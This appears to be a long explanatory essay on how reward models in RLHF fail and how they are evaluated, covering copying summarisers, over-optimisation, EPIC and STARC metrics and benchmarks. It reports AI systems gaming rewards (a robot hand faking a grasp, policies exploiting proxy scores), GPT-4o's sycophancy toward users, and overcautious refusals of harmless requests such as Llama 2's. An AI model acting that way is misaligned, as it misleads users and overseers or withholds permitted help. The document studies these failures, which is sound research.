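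The known reward also made failures visible. In the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on the program's comparisons improved a lot but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. A researcher watching the videos without the game score might have seen only the improvement.

In the robot experiments, the simulator's original reward functions penalized large torques (twisting forces at the joints). Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people can't see torque in a video. That was fair for testing whether the algorithm could learn what raters could see, but it also meant that the "true" reward no longer included something the simulator's designers had cared about and raters could not judge.

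For new behaviours, there was no hidden true reward to score the policy against. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 of their own comparisons, in less than an hour, and published videos so that others could judge the result. Video is probably enough to judge a backflip, but it is less reliable when a behaviour can look right without being right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robotic hand trained from human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

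### The copying summarisers

Language models are nearly always in the same position as the backflipping robot. Lambert and colleagues point out that RLHF took its optimisation methods from control theory, where success is clearly defined, and applied them to language, where it often isn't. They write that, in current practice, a reward model is "deemed good when it is good for the downstream task".

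The 2019 work by Ziegler and colleagues is the best-documented example of how this can go wrong. They trained models with 60,000 human labels to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. To compare two models, they asked three raters to pick the best summary of each text under the same instructions as in training, and went with the majority. The trained models won the following shares:

| Trained model compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
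|---|---|---|
| The original language model | 96% | 91% |
| A model trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row shows that raters liked the policy trained on 60,000 human judgments less than a program that copies the opening of the text. The other rows alone would have suggested that the training was a success. Raters also preferred the copying program to the human-written summaries, 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news.

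Ziegler and colleagues found that their models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The models were selective about what they copied. The Reddit model copied a post's first three words in 28% of cases, but almost never when the post opened with "hi" or "ok". The original language model also skipped greetings, so the researchers could not conclude that the reward model had learned what belongs in a summary, beyond learning to reward copying.

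Copying helped keep the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues read 30 summaries per dataset themselves and found that the copying models had made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model that first learned to imitate human summaries and then trained on the same kind of feedback copied far less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, so copying was an easy way to meet them. That would explain why raters preferred copying to bad paraphrase. Ziegler and colleagues say it does not explain why raters also preferred copying to summaries written by people, and they concluded that the raters were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

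They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who had trained it. A high win rate shows that the reward model and the policy have fitted those raters' judgments. If the judgments have a flaw, training pushes the policy to exploit it, and the evaluation counts that as success. In the robot experiments, a flaw in the raters' choices would have lowered the score, because the score came from a source other than the raters.

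All the evidence that something was wrong came from outside the raters' preferences between trained models. It came from the three-sentence program, the count of copied sentences, the researchers' own reading, and ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE gave the copying models slightly lower scores than the models that only imitated human summaries, although raters had preferred the copying models by large margins. ROUGE is too crude to train on alone, but its errors were different from the raters' errors. The researchers checked their models' outputs themselves throughout the project. They trusted their own judgments more than the raters', but felt uneasy about publishing them as results and reported only the accuracy check.

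Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the general problem an *objective mismatch*. The reward model learns to predict choices, the policy learns to score well on the reward model, and the developer's evaluations measure something else. Each step can succeed by its own measure while the others fail. Engineers commonly take a rising reward during training as a sign that the model is improving, but Lambert and Calandra stress that this link "is not proven". One of their examples is Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (to stop a running program), apparently because it associated the word with violence. They suspect that the reward model had overvalued cautious phrases.

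### A goal that never disappears

Reward models can go wrong even when raters make no mistakes. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied an agent on an 11 by 11 grid. A goal block appears in one of two corners, and the agent earns 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from pictures of the grid before and after each move, using the true reward as the label, so the labels contained no human error.

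The network nevertheless learned a different rule, which outputs 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. The two rules always agreed during training because the goal went out of sight only when the agent stood on it. The researchers found the difference by giving the network pictures that could not occur in training.

| After the move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
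| The goal is visible and the agent is elsewhere | 0 | about 0 |
| The agent covers the only goal | 1 | about 1 |
| There are two goals and the agent covers one | 1 | about 0 |
| There is no goal anywhere | 0 | about 1 |

Nobody could have found this by watching a policy in the original grid, and a moderate change to the grid did not reveal it either. When the researchers put goals in both corners and trained new policies there, the learned reward produced almost the same results as the true one, although its values were wrong. It gave about 0 for covering a goal and slightly less for anything else, so covering a goal was still the best choice.

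Michaud and colleagues then describe a change that would be fatal. Imagine an object that removes every goal from the grid when the agent touches it. Suppose the object is two steps away and the goal six, the discount factor is 0.9, and only the first reward of each trip counts:

| | Going to the object | Going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 |

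A policy trained on the learned reward moves toward the object and gets no true reward. The inverse learning error was zero in the original grid and is 0.53 here, although both reward functions are unchanged.

A policy can also fail without any change to the environment. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) distinguish the agent that trains alongside the reward model and supplies the clips for comparison from a new agent trained from scratch on the frozen reward model. Most earlier work had tested only the first. In one experiment with a simulated running robot and comparisons generated from a known reward, they gave the first agent between 1 million and 8 million steps of practice while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The first agent improved with more practice, but new agents trained on the resulting reward models did worse.

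They think this happens because a well-practised agent mostly produces good clips, so the reward model is trained on few examples of how a beginner gets from bad running to good running, and it guides beginners poorly. In a second experiment, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms. It spent most of its time in the correct room, so the reward model had little data about the other one and sometimes mistakenly gave high scores there. Some new agents found those scores and ended up with almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed the failures in this small world but hardly affected the original agent, so a developer who tested only that agent would have seen no reason to do it. The researchers caution that their tasks were simple and that the same remedies may not work at larger scale.

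For a language model, training the policy is itself a change of setting. Suppose that in the comparison data, every answer with a list of sources cited real ones. A reward model could learn to reward the list whether or not the sources exist, and still predict the raters' choices perfectly. It fails when the policy, trained to score higher, starts adding lists of invented sources to answers that have no real ones.

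### Scores that rise while quality falls

In over-optimisation, the policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while its real quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022 with models of the GPT-3 family. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the policies' gold scores, which a developer doesn't have in practice.

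They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n, which simply keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. For each method, one curve fitted the gold score R. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy,

best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the gold score is 1.25, and reaching it takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. With 60,000 answers, the gold score falls to 1.16, even though the selected answers have higher proxy scores than those at the peak. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up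 to 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" discusses four explanations for the gap between proxy and gold scores. If the proxy equals the gold score plus random noise, picking the highest scores partly means picking lucky noise. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this makes gains smaller than expected but never turns them into losses. A similar effect is expected if the proxy rewards a feature that merely tends to accompany quality. The paper attributes the decline in gold score mainly to answers that are unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps, and trained models had been seen writing very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The paper also discusses policies that manipulate the proxy, but its own models were not thought capable of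 this.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point. The researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings.

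Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they show the same pattern and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data can take a policy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

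√(the smaller of log M and K)

So a developer should let the budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. If the rule held exactly and data were the limiting factor, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 11%. The predicted dependence on data fitted the experiments closely, even when the researchers made the gold model's choices noisy enough to flip a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, the logarithm itself fitted about as well as its square root.

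These curves measure how far a policy can be optimised before it exploits the difference between the reward model and its labels. They don't measure the difference between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. The copying summarisers failed because of this second difference. If the gold model had learned the raters' preference for copying, the gold score would have risen as the summaries got worse. Aouad and colleagues name tests with human preferences as a next step.

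### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had passed most of its tests, but it became the company's best-known failure of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

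The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, the new version had generally done well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who judged the model by talking to it, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to trust the positive results over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

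Six years earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had warned against having the same people whose preferences trained a model evaluate it. OpenAI's case was milder, since the trial users had not supplied the training ratings. But thumbs-up ratings were both a measure in such trials and part of the new reward. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in the trial. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, the company also wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

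OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to stop a release, even when user trials look good. This gives more weight to the testers' impressions, which seems right, since they had noticed something that didn't show up in the company's measurements. But the new tests cover only sycophancy, and the next unwanted trait may be one that nobody has thought to measure.

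### What users meet

There is still a good case for judging reward models by behaviour. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with an email reads an answer and never sees a reward score. If a policy behaves well wherever people use it, an odd rule inside its reward model has done them no harm. In the grid with two goals, the learned reward was wrong about almost every move but the policy was fine, so rejecting the reward for its wrong numbers would have meant discarding a usable policy. McKinney and colleagues accept this for anyone who only needs a passable policy in its training environment. Such a person can keep the policy and discard the reward, though in the researchers' view the method has then learned a policy and not really a reward function.

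Looking at behaviour also tests everything at once. During the 2019 project, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, and of the KL penalty along with it. The model kept writing fluent text but aimed for whatever raters liked least. Because the instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, it soon wrote nothing else. A test of the reward model alone might have found nothing wrong, since its scores could have been perfectly accurate before the error reversed them. Anyone who read the output would have known immediately. (The researchers were asleep, and found out when the training had finished.)

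In the GPT-4o case, expert testers and then the public noticed the problem from the model's behaviour. Most of the measures the company had used to assess that behaviour shared one blind spot. The episode is therefore more a reason to use judges who had no part in the training, and to observe models for longer, than a reason to stop judging models by what they do.

The defence is much weaker if the reward model is used to train more than one policy. Lambert and colleagues note that a company may reuse a private reward model to train its next system. That system may start from a different model, train for longer or answer different questions, and the old policy's good behaviour is little evidence that the reward model will work well under those conditions. The policy's behaviour is also little help in fixing problems. Michaud and colleagues point out that when a policy behaves badly, the developer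 often can't tell from its behaviour whether the reward was wrong or the training algorithm failed to find a good policy for it.

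## Testing the learned reward directly

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one without training a policy, which separates faults in the reward from faults in the training. They also worried that a bad reward could go unnoticed. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent that can reach A goes there, and its behavior looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice, instead of B.

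### What a fair comparison leaves out

Comparing two reward functions value by value is misleading because several changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. Examples include multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and adding a constant to every step's reward when all episodes have the same length.

A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Give every state s a credit Φ(s), and add

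γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trip the credits of the states in between cancel. Only the credit of the starting state remains, plus a final term that discounting shrinks towards zero, so all policies with the same start gain or lose the same amount. The two changes to the commuter's rewards in the earlier example were shaping of this kind, with a credit of 100 for the café.

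### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

For example, a robot could move between a hall and a workshop, choosing at each step to stay or switch rooms. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends in the workshop, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Move | True reward | Learned reward X | Learned reward Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to workshop | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Workshop to hall | 0 | −10 | 1 |
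| Workshop to workshop | 1 | 1 | 0 |

X is the true reward doubled, with a shaping credit of 10 for the workshop. A robot trained on X goes to the workshop and stays there. Y rewards changing rooms, so a robot trained on it goes back and forth forever. Y still looks much closer to the true reward, because its two errors are only 1 point each and X's are 10.

Gleave and colleagues' measure, *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), first converts each reward to a standard form without shaping. Write m(s) for the average reward of the moves out of state s, and m for the average over all moves. If every move counts equally, the standard form is

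C(s → s′) = R(s → s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm

For X, the averages are 5.5 for the hall, −4.5 for the workshop and 0.5 overall, so the move from hall to workshop becomes

11 + 0.9 × (−4.5) − 5.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

In the order of the table, the standard forms are

true reward: −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5

X: −1, 1, −1, 1

Y: −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5

The second step computes the correlation ρ between two standard forms, which removes the scale, and turns it into a distance:

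distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

X correlates perfectly with the true reward, so its distance is 0. Y has a correlation of 0 and a distance of 0.71. The true reward with every sign reversed would have a distance of 1.

The distance also limits *regret*, which here means the true return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. Gleave and colleagues proved that

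regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards. K is large if the moves used to compute the distance seldom include the moves that the two best policies make. The bound applies even in environments where nobody has tested the reward, as long as K accounts for them. It is very loose, though. For Y it allows a regret of more than 300, when the best policy from the hall is worth only 10. The actual regret is 4.7, because going back and forth is worth 5.3. So in practice the bound promises little unless the distance is close to zero.

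Experiments were more encouraging. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a simulated maze in several ways, using artificial data from a known reward. They then trained new policies on each, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Reward | EPIC distance from the truth | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy | New policy, wall moved |
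|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| IRL, rewarding states | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| IRL, rewarding states and actions | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Both IRL rewards looked fine when judged by the policies trained alongside them, but new policies trained on them failed. The EPIC distance indicated this problem in advance. McKinney and colleagues later studied the same pattern.

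EPIC did not detect the problem with the last reward, Mirage, which the researchers had designed to defeat such measures. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The distance was 0.02 when computed on the moves of a randomly acting agent, which rarely found that spot, and rose to 0.40 with moves from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering a broad range of plausible moves. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC may then evaluate a learned reward on moves unlike the reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate.

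### STARC: how much is at stake

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) objected that EPIC's bound compares regret with the size of the numbers in the reward function, which can be huge even if no policy does much better than any other. They instead compare regret with the gap between the best and worst policies. For the robot starting in the hall, that gap is 10, so Y's regret of 4.7 is 47% of the largest possible regret.

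STARC metrics (for "standardised reward comparison") have three steps, each of which leaves the designer some choice. In one version, the first step takes a fixed policy, such as moving at random, and computes its value V(s) from every state. It then replaces the reward for taking action a in state s by

the average, over possible next states s′, of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

Under X, moving at random is worth 10 from the hall and 0 from the workshop. The move from hall to workshop becomes 11 − 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, the same value as in EPIC. The second step divides the list of values by its Euclidean length, which turns X's list of −1, 1, −1, 1 into the true reward's list. The third step measures the distance between the results. X is again at distance 0 from the true reward, and Y is at √2 ≈ 1.41, where the maximum is 2.

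The two methods differ when chance affects what happens. Suppose a button opens one of two doors with equal odds. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for either door, and another gives 2 for the left door and 0 for the right. Pressing the button is worth 1 on average under both, so STARC treats them as identical, while EPIC doesn't. EPIC is more useful to someone who doesn't know where the policy will run, because the two functions would value the button differently if the odds changed to 60–40.

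STARC's guarantee works in both directions. Suppose the learned reward rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1. Switching from policy 1 to policy 2 then loses at most

U × (best − worst) × distance

of true return, and for some such pair of policies it loses at least

L × (best − worst) × distance

where U and L are positive constants that don't depend on the two rewards. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Since the result covers any two policies, it also applies to training that stops early. Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC offers neither guarantee when losses are measured this way, and that any measure with both must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

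Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for this version of STARC and 0.78 for EPIC. In larger environments, the distances have to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward, so the rewards were still in the right order.

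### Why a small average error can be expensive

A simpler test is to check the learned reward against new data of the kind it was trained on. Skalse and colleagues consider this test unsatisfactory because optimising a reward changes which situations occur. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

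For example, suppose one kind of bad response makes up 1 in 10,000 of a starting language model's outputs, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points. The reward model scores everything else correctly, and all other responses are equally good. The average error is then 0.001 points, and a test on 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of including no bad ones. But under the KL penalty with β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the bad response by e^10, or about 22,000, and produces it 69% of the time. With β = 2, the figure is 1.5%. The average error is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it whether the trained model will be safe to use.

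### Benchmarks for reward models

EPIC and STARC are hard to apply to language models, mainly because, as *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) notes, RLHF may offer no true reward to compare with. The reward changes that leave the optimal policy unchanged are also different. When a response is the whole episode, adding a separate constant for each prompt leaves the policy unchanged. Under a fixed KL penalty, however, rescaling the reward can change the policy, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient β.

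Developers therefore mostly measure accuracy, which is how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response that people chose or that is known to be better. *RewardBench* (2024) made this a public test. It pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and its prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety. Some pairs contain correct code and code with a bug, while others contain a proper refusal and a harmful answer.

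*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced RewardBench with a harder test based on new human prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. Except in the ties cases, the reward model must pick the one good response from four. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Some of that drop may come from the format, since guessing scores 25% with four responses and 50% with the original's two.

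A reward model benchmark is useful to a developer if its scores predict how good the trained language model will be. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* by training copies of one language model with different reward models and letting the public vote on the resulting models in Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, higher *RewardBench* scores went with worse results. Frick and colleagues argue that benchmarks often contain artificially made bad answers, unlike the ones a reward model has to judge during training.

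Their own benchmark combines 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes, cast by 6,120 people, with 2,555 questions that have checkable answers. Each question has 32 answers from the same language model, so the reward model has to tell a model's good attempts from its bad ones. They also recorded how the quality of the top-scored answer changed as the reward model chose from more attempts. On programming tasks, many reward models eventually picked worse answers as the number of attempts grew, a small-scale case of over-optimisation.

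Reward models did poorly on questions with checkable answers. The best one in 2024 rated a correct answer above an incorrect one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A 340-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia scored 49% on the programming questions.

Chatbot Arena votes are a better standard than artificial pairs, but voters may share the raters' biases.

Later benchmarks are also meant to predict the results of training. Malik and colleagues report a high correlation between *RewardBench 2* scores and downstream performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences, compared its scores with the results of both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. It reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with the quality of the resulting policies than other benchmarks' scores do.

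### An accurate reward can train slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give one reason accuracy can fail to predict training results. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs noticeable differences between the scores of the responses that the model being trained currently writes. They measure these differences by the *reward variance*, the average squared distance of these scores from their mean.

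Suppose a language model writes response A about half the time, a worse response B about half the time, and everything else very rarely. One reward model ranks all responses correctly but scores A at 0.51 and B at 0.50, using the rest of its range on responses that almost never occur. The variance of its scores across the language model's responses is about 0.005² = 0.000025. Another reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0 but ranks the rare responses wrongly. Its variance is about 0.5² = 0.25, which is 10,000 times as large.

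Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount has a lower limit that grows in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so in this example the limit is about 22 times as high for the perfectly accurate model. They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets almost every pair wrong. The second proof uses a simplified policy that adjusts the probability of each response separately, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some of these experiments, training on a learned reward even worked better than training on the true one, as it had for some of Christiano and colleagues' robots.

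Reward variance depends on which responses the language model tends to write, so a reward model that works well for one language model can be a poor choice for another. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score can't reflect this. High variance also isn't enough on its own, because an inaccurate reward model with high variance can quickly push training in the wrong direction.

A reward's fidelity is different from its usefulness for training. Engineers add shaping terms to give an agent earlier guidance, but EPIC and STARC deliberately remove them, so two rewards at distance zero can differ greatly in how fast an agent learns from them. Conversely, Kaufmann and colleagues note that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model, and they recommend evaluating both.

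### Inferring the reward from a trained model

IRL has also returned as a way to find out what RLHF taught a model. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's responses before and after RLHF. It trains a network to score each response from the RLHF-trained model above four from the original. In theory, the scores then reflect how much more likely RLHF has made each response, which depends directly on the reward.

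This use of IRL avoids much of the difficulty of modelling human behaviour, which doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same exponential form as the formula, although real training reaches that policy only approximately.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The recovered rewards ranked responses much as the originals did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89, and put 84% to 88% of pairs in the same order. When the researchers trained new policies on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new policies' answers to those of the original RLHF models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

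They then broke the recovered reward into interpretable features. For a model that wrote needlessly long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, including restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. Penalising such features in an overcautious model cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so it helps least with problems nobody has noticed yet.

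*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) applied IRL to small language models trained to avoid toxic text. Its method gives extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward misranks or scores nearly equally. A model retrained with the resulting reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the original reward.

They also measured accuracy and fidelity separately. The version that best distinguished toxic from non-toxic text had a STARC distance of 0.82 from the original reward, worse than the 0.71 of the standard method it was based on. Another version reached 0.63 but was a weaker classifier. According to the paper's text, the best classifier had the lowest distance, but its table contradicts this. An auditor who wants to know what a model was trained to do would prefer the 0.63 version.

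In both projects, the "ground truth" was the reward used in training. If that reward had been higher for flattery, a perfect audit would have recovered the preference without showing that it was a mistake.

### What agreement between reward models can prove

When nobody knows the true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models with different methods or data and using reward distances to see which ones end up close together. They consider a larger cluster more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at a similar answer. That is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but agreement is weak evidence if all the data come from raters with the same bias, since every model may then learn that bias.

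Disagreement is more informative. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so for two reward models A and B,

distance(A, B) ≤ distance(A, truth) + distance(B, truth)

If A and B are 0.6 apart, at least one of them is 0.3 or more from the true reward, whatever that reward is. The calculation doesn't show which one, so a developer needs a source of information outside the reward models, such as a program that can check the answers or a person who can say which response is better and why.

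## Deliberate engineering bets and forgotten lessons

A simplification is less dangerous if the people who made it know they did, because they can watch for the point where it stops holding. Four tests help to tell whether RLHF's simplifications were deliberate bets: whether the researchers stated the simplification, gave a reason for it, measured its downsides, and said when it should be revisited. Few engineering papers would pass all four for every simplification they make, so failing one or two is no sign of carelessness, but if a simplification fails all four, probably nobody considered it.

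The table applies the tests to the papers behind the method's development from Atari games in 2017 to InstructGPT in 2022. It also covers two 2018 works by some of the same people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a research agenda for training agents on rewards learned from a user's feedback. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added human demonstrations to the comparisons used to train the Atari agents.

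| Simplification | Stated | Reason | Cost measured | When to revisit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short episodes | Yes, for clips and for single responses | Raters' time, for clips | Clips against single frames, but not single responses against conversations | For tasks with delayed effects |
| One noise formula | Yes, in 2017 | Only for the 10% correction | No reported test of the correction | Not stated |
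| Many raters treated as one | Yes, in 2018 and 2022 | Lower cost and closer contact with a small team | Partly, by predicting other raters' choices | When a text mainly affects a minority |
| Fixed preferences | Yes for freezing the reward model, no for people staying the same | Quality control, for freezing | Yes for freezing, no for people | With each new batch, for freezing |
| Judging the reward by the policy | Yes, in 2022 | Prompts are often unclear, so someone has to interpret them | In Atari, where the game supplies the true reward | Not stated |

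Pooling the raters comes closest to a deliberate bet. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team to about 40 people so that they could stay in close contact with them. They paid for only one judgment per comparison, and explained that several would have helped them find the questions on which no single model was likely to suit all their raters. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had found that agents learned some Atari games slightly less well from people's comparisons than from a program's, and gave inconsistency between contractors working on the same run as one possible explanation. Neither team measured how much of any loss came from pooling.

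The InstructGPT project changed its labeling in a way that bears on the assumption of short episodes. Raters initially had to judge whether each output was potentially harmful, which meant considering its consequences as well as the text. The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and instead asked narrower ones, such as whether the text contained violence. That is a sensible reason to distrust raters' forecasts, but the change meant that raters no longer judged harms that depended on later use.

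Ouyang and colleagues also made their evaluation a harder test than asking the same people the same question again. A second group of raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The researchers changed the instructions too. They told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared more about those.

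The most direct measurements of a learned reward came from the 2018 Atari work by Ibarz and colleagues, and Leike and colleagues reproduced two of them. The first compared the learned reward with the true one in nine games. The two agreed well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, but poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. For the second, Ibarz and colleagues froze their best reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score on the reward model rose while its score in the game fell sharply. Some of RLHF's developers therefore knew in 2018 that a reward model that had worked for one policy could ruin the next one trained on it, five years before McKinney and colleagues studied the problem in detail.

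### What Christiano and Leike had in mind

Christiano very likely remembered the objections to IRL, since he criticised its simple error models in 2015 and led the paper that used one two years later. He had also studied Abbeel and Ng's algorithm closely. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares it with his own proposal, in which a classifier learns to tell a person's behaviour from that of every policy found so far, and the learner then looks for a policy whose behaviour the classifier misclassifies as the person's. He called the correspondence "essentially perfect" and attributed the main differences to Abbeel and Ng's simplifying assumptions that the reward is a weighted sum of given features and that the learner can do as well as the human on any such reward.

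Christiano used a video game to show how the second assumption can fail. Suppose the human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The classifier may learn the rule that anyone who collects stars is human. A learner trained on that rule keeps trying to collect stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Christiano suggested that the player look at the rule, stop collecting stars and let the classifier learn again.

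Christiano did read IRL papers for their assumptions, but neither of the two he identified is among the five simplifications in the table. The proposal he was comparing also relied on imitation, not on comparisons by raters. The essay is therefore weak evidence that the 2017 team considered the noise formula or the pooling of raters.

In 2023, Christiano wrote that he had expected simple versions of training on human judgments to run into trouble because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate. Before 2017, however, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they were not interested in the deeper difficulties. He wanted to get the basic method working first and then move on to methods in which AI systems help people judge.

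On this account, RLHF as a whole was a deliberate bet with known weaknesses. Explanations given years after a project succeeded deserve some caution, but the 2017 paper is consistent with this one. Christiano and colleagues put much of their effort into showing that the method was affordable, and estimated that an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour. But a deliberate bet on the whole programme doesn't mean that anyone decided on each part separately.

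Leike and colleagues wrote down two assumptions in advance:

1. A system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough.
2. For many tasks, judging the outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

They based the first on the observations that most people can learn what others intend and that machine learning handles fuzzy concepts well, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, if it has enough labelled examples. They gave an exception to the second. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may take as much work as answering it, though judging is easier again if the user also wants an explanation.

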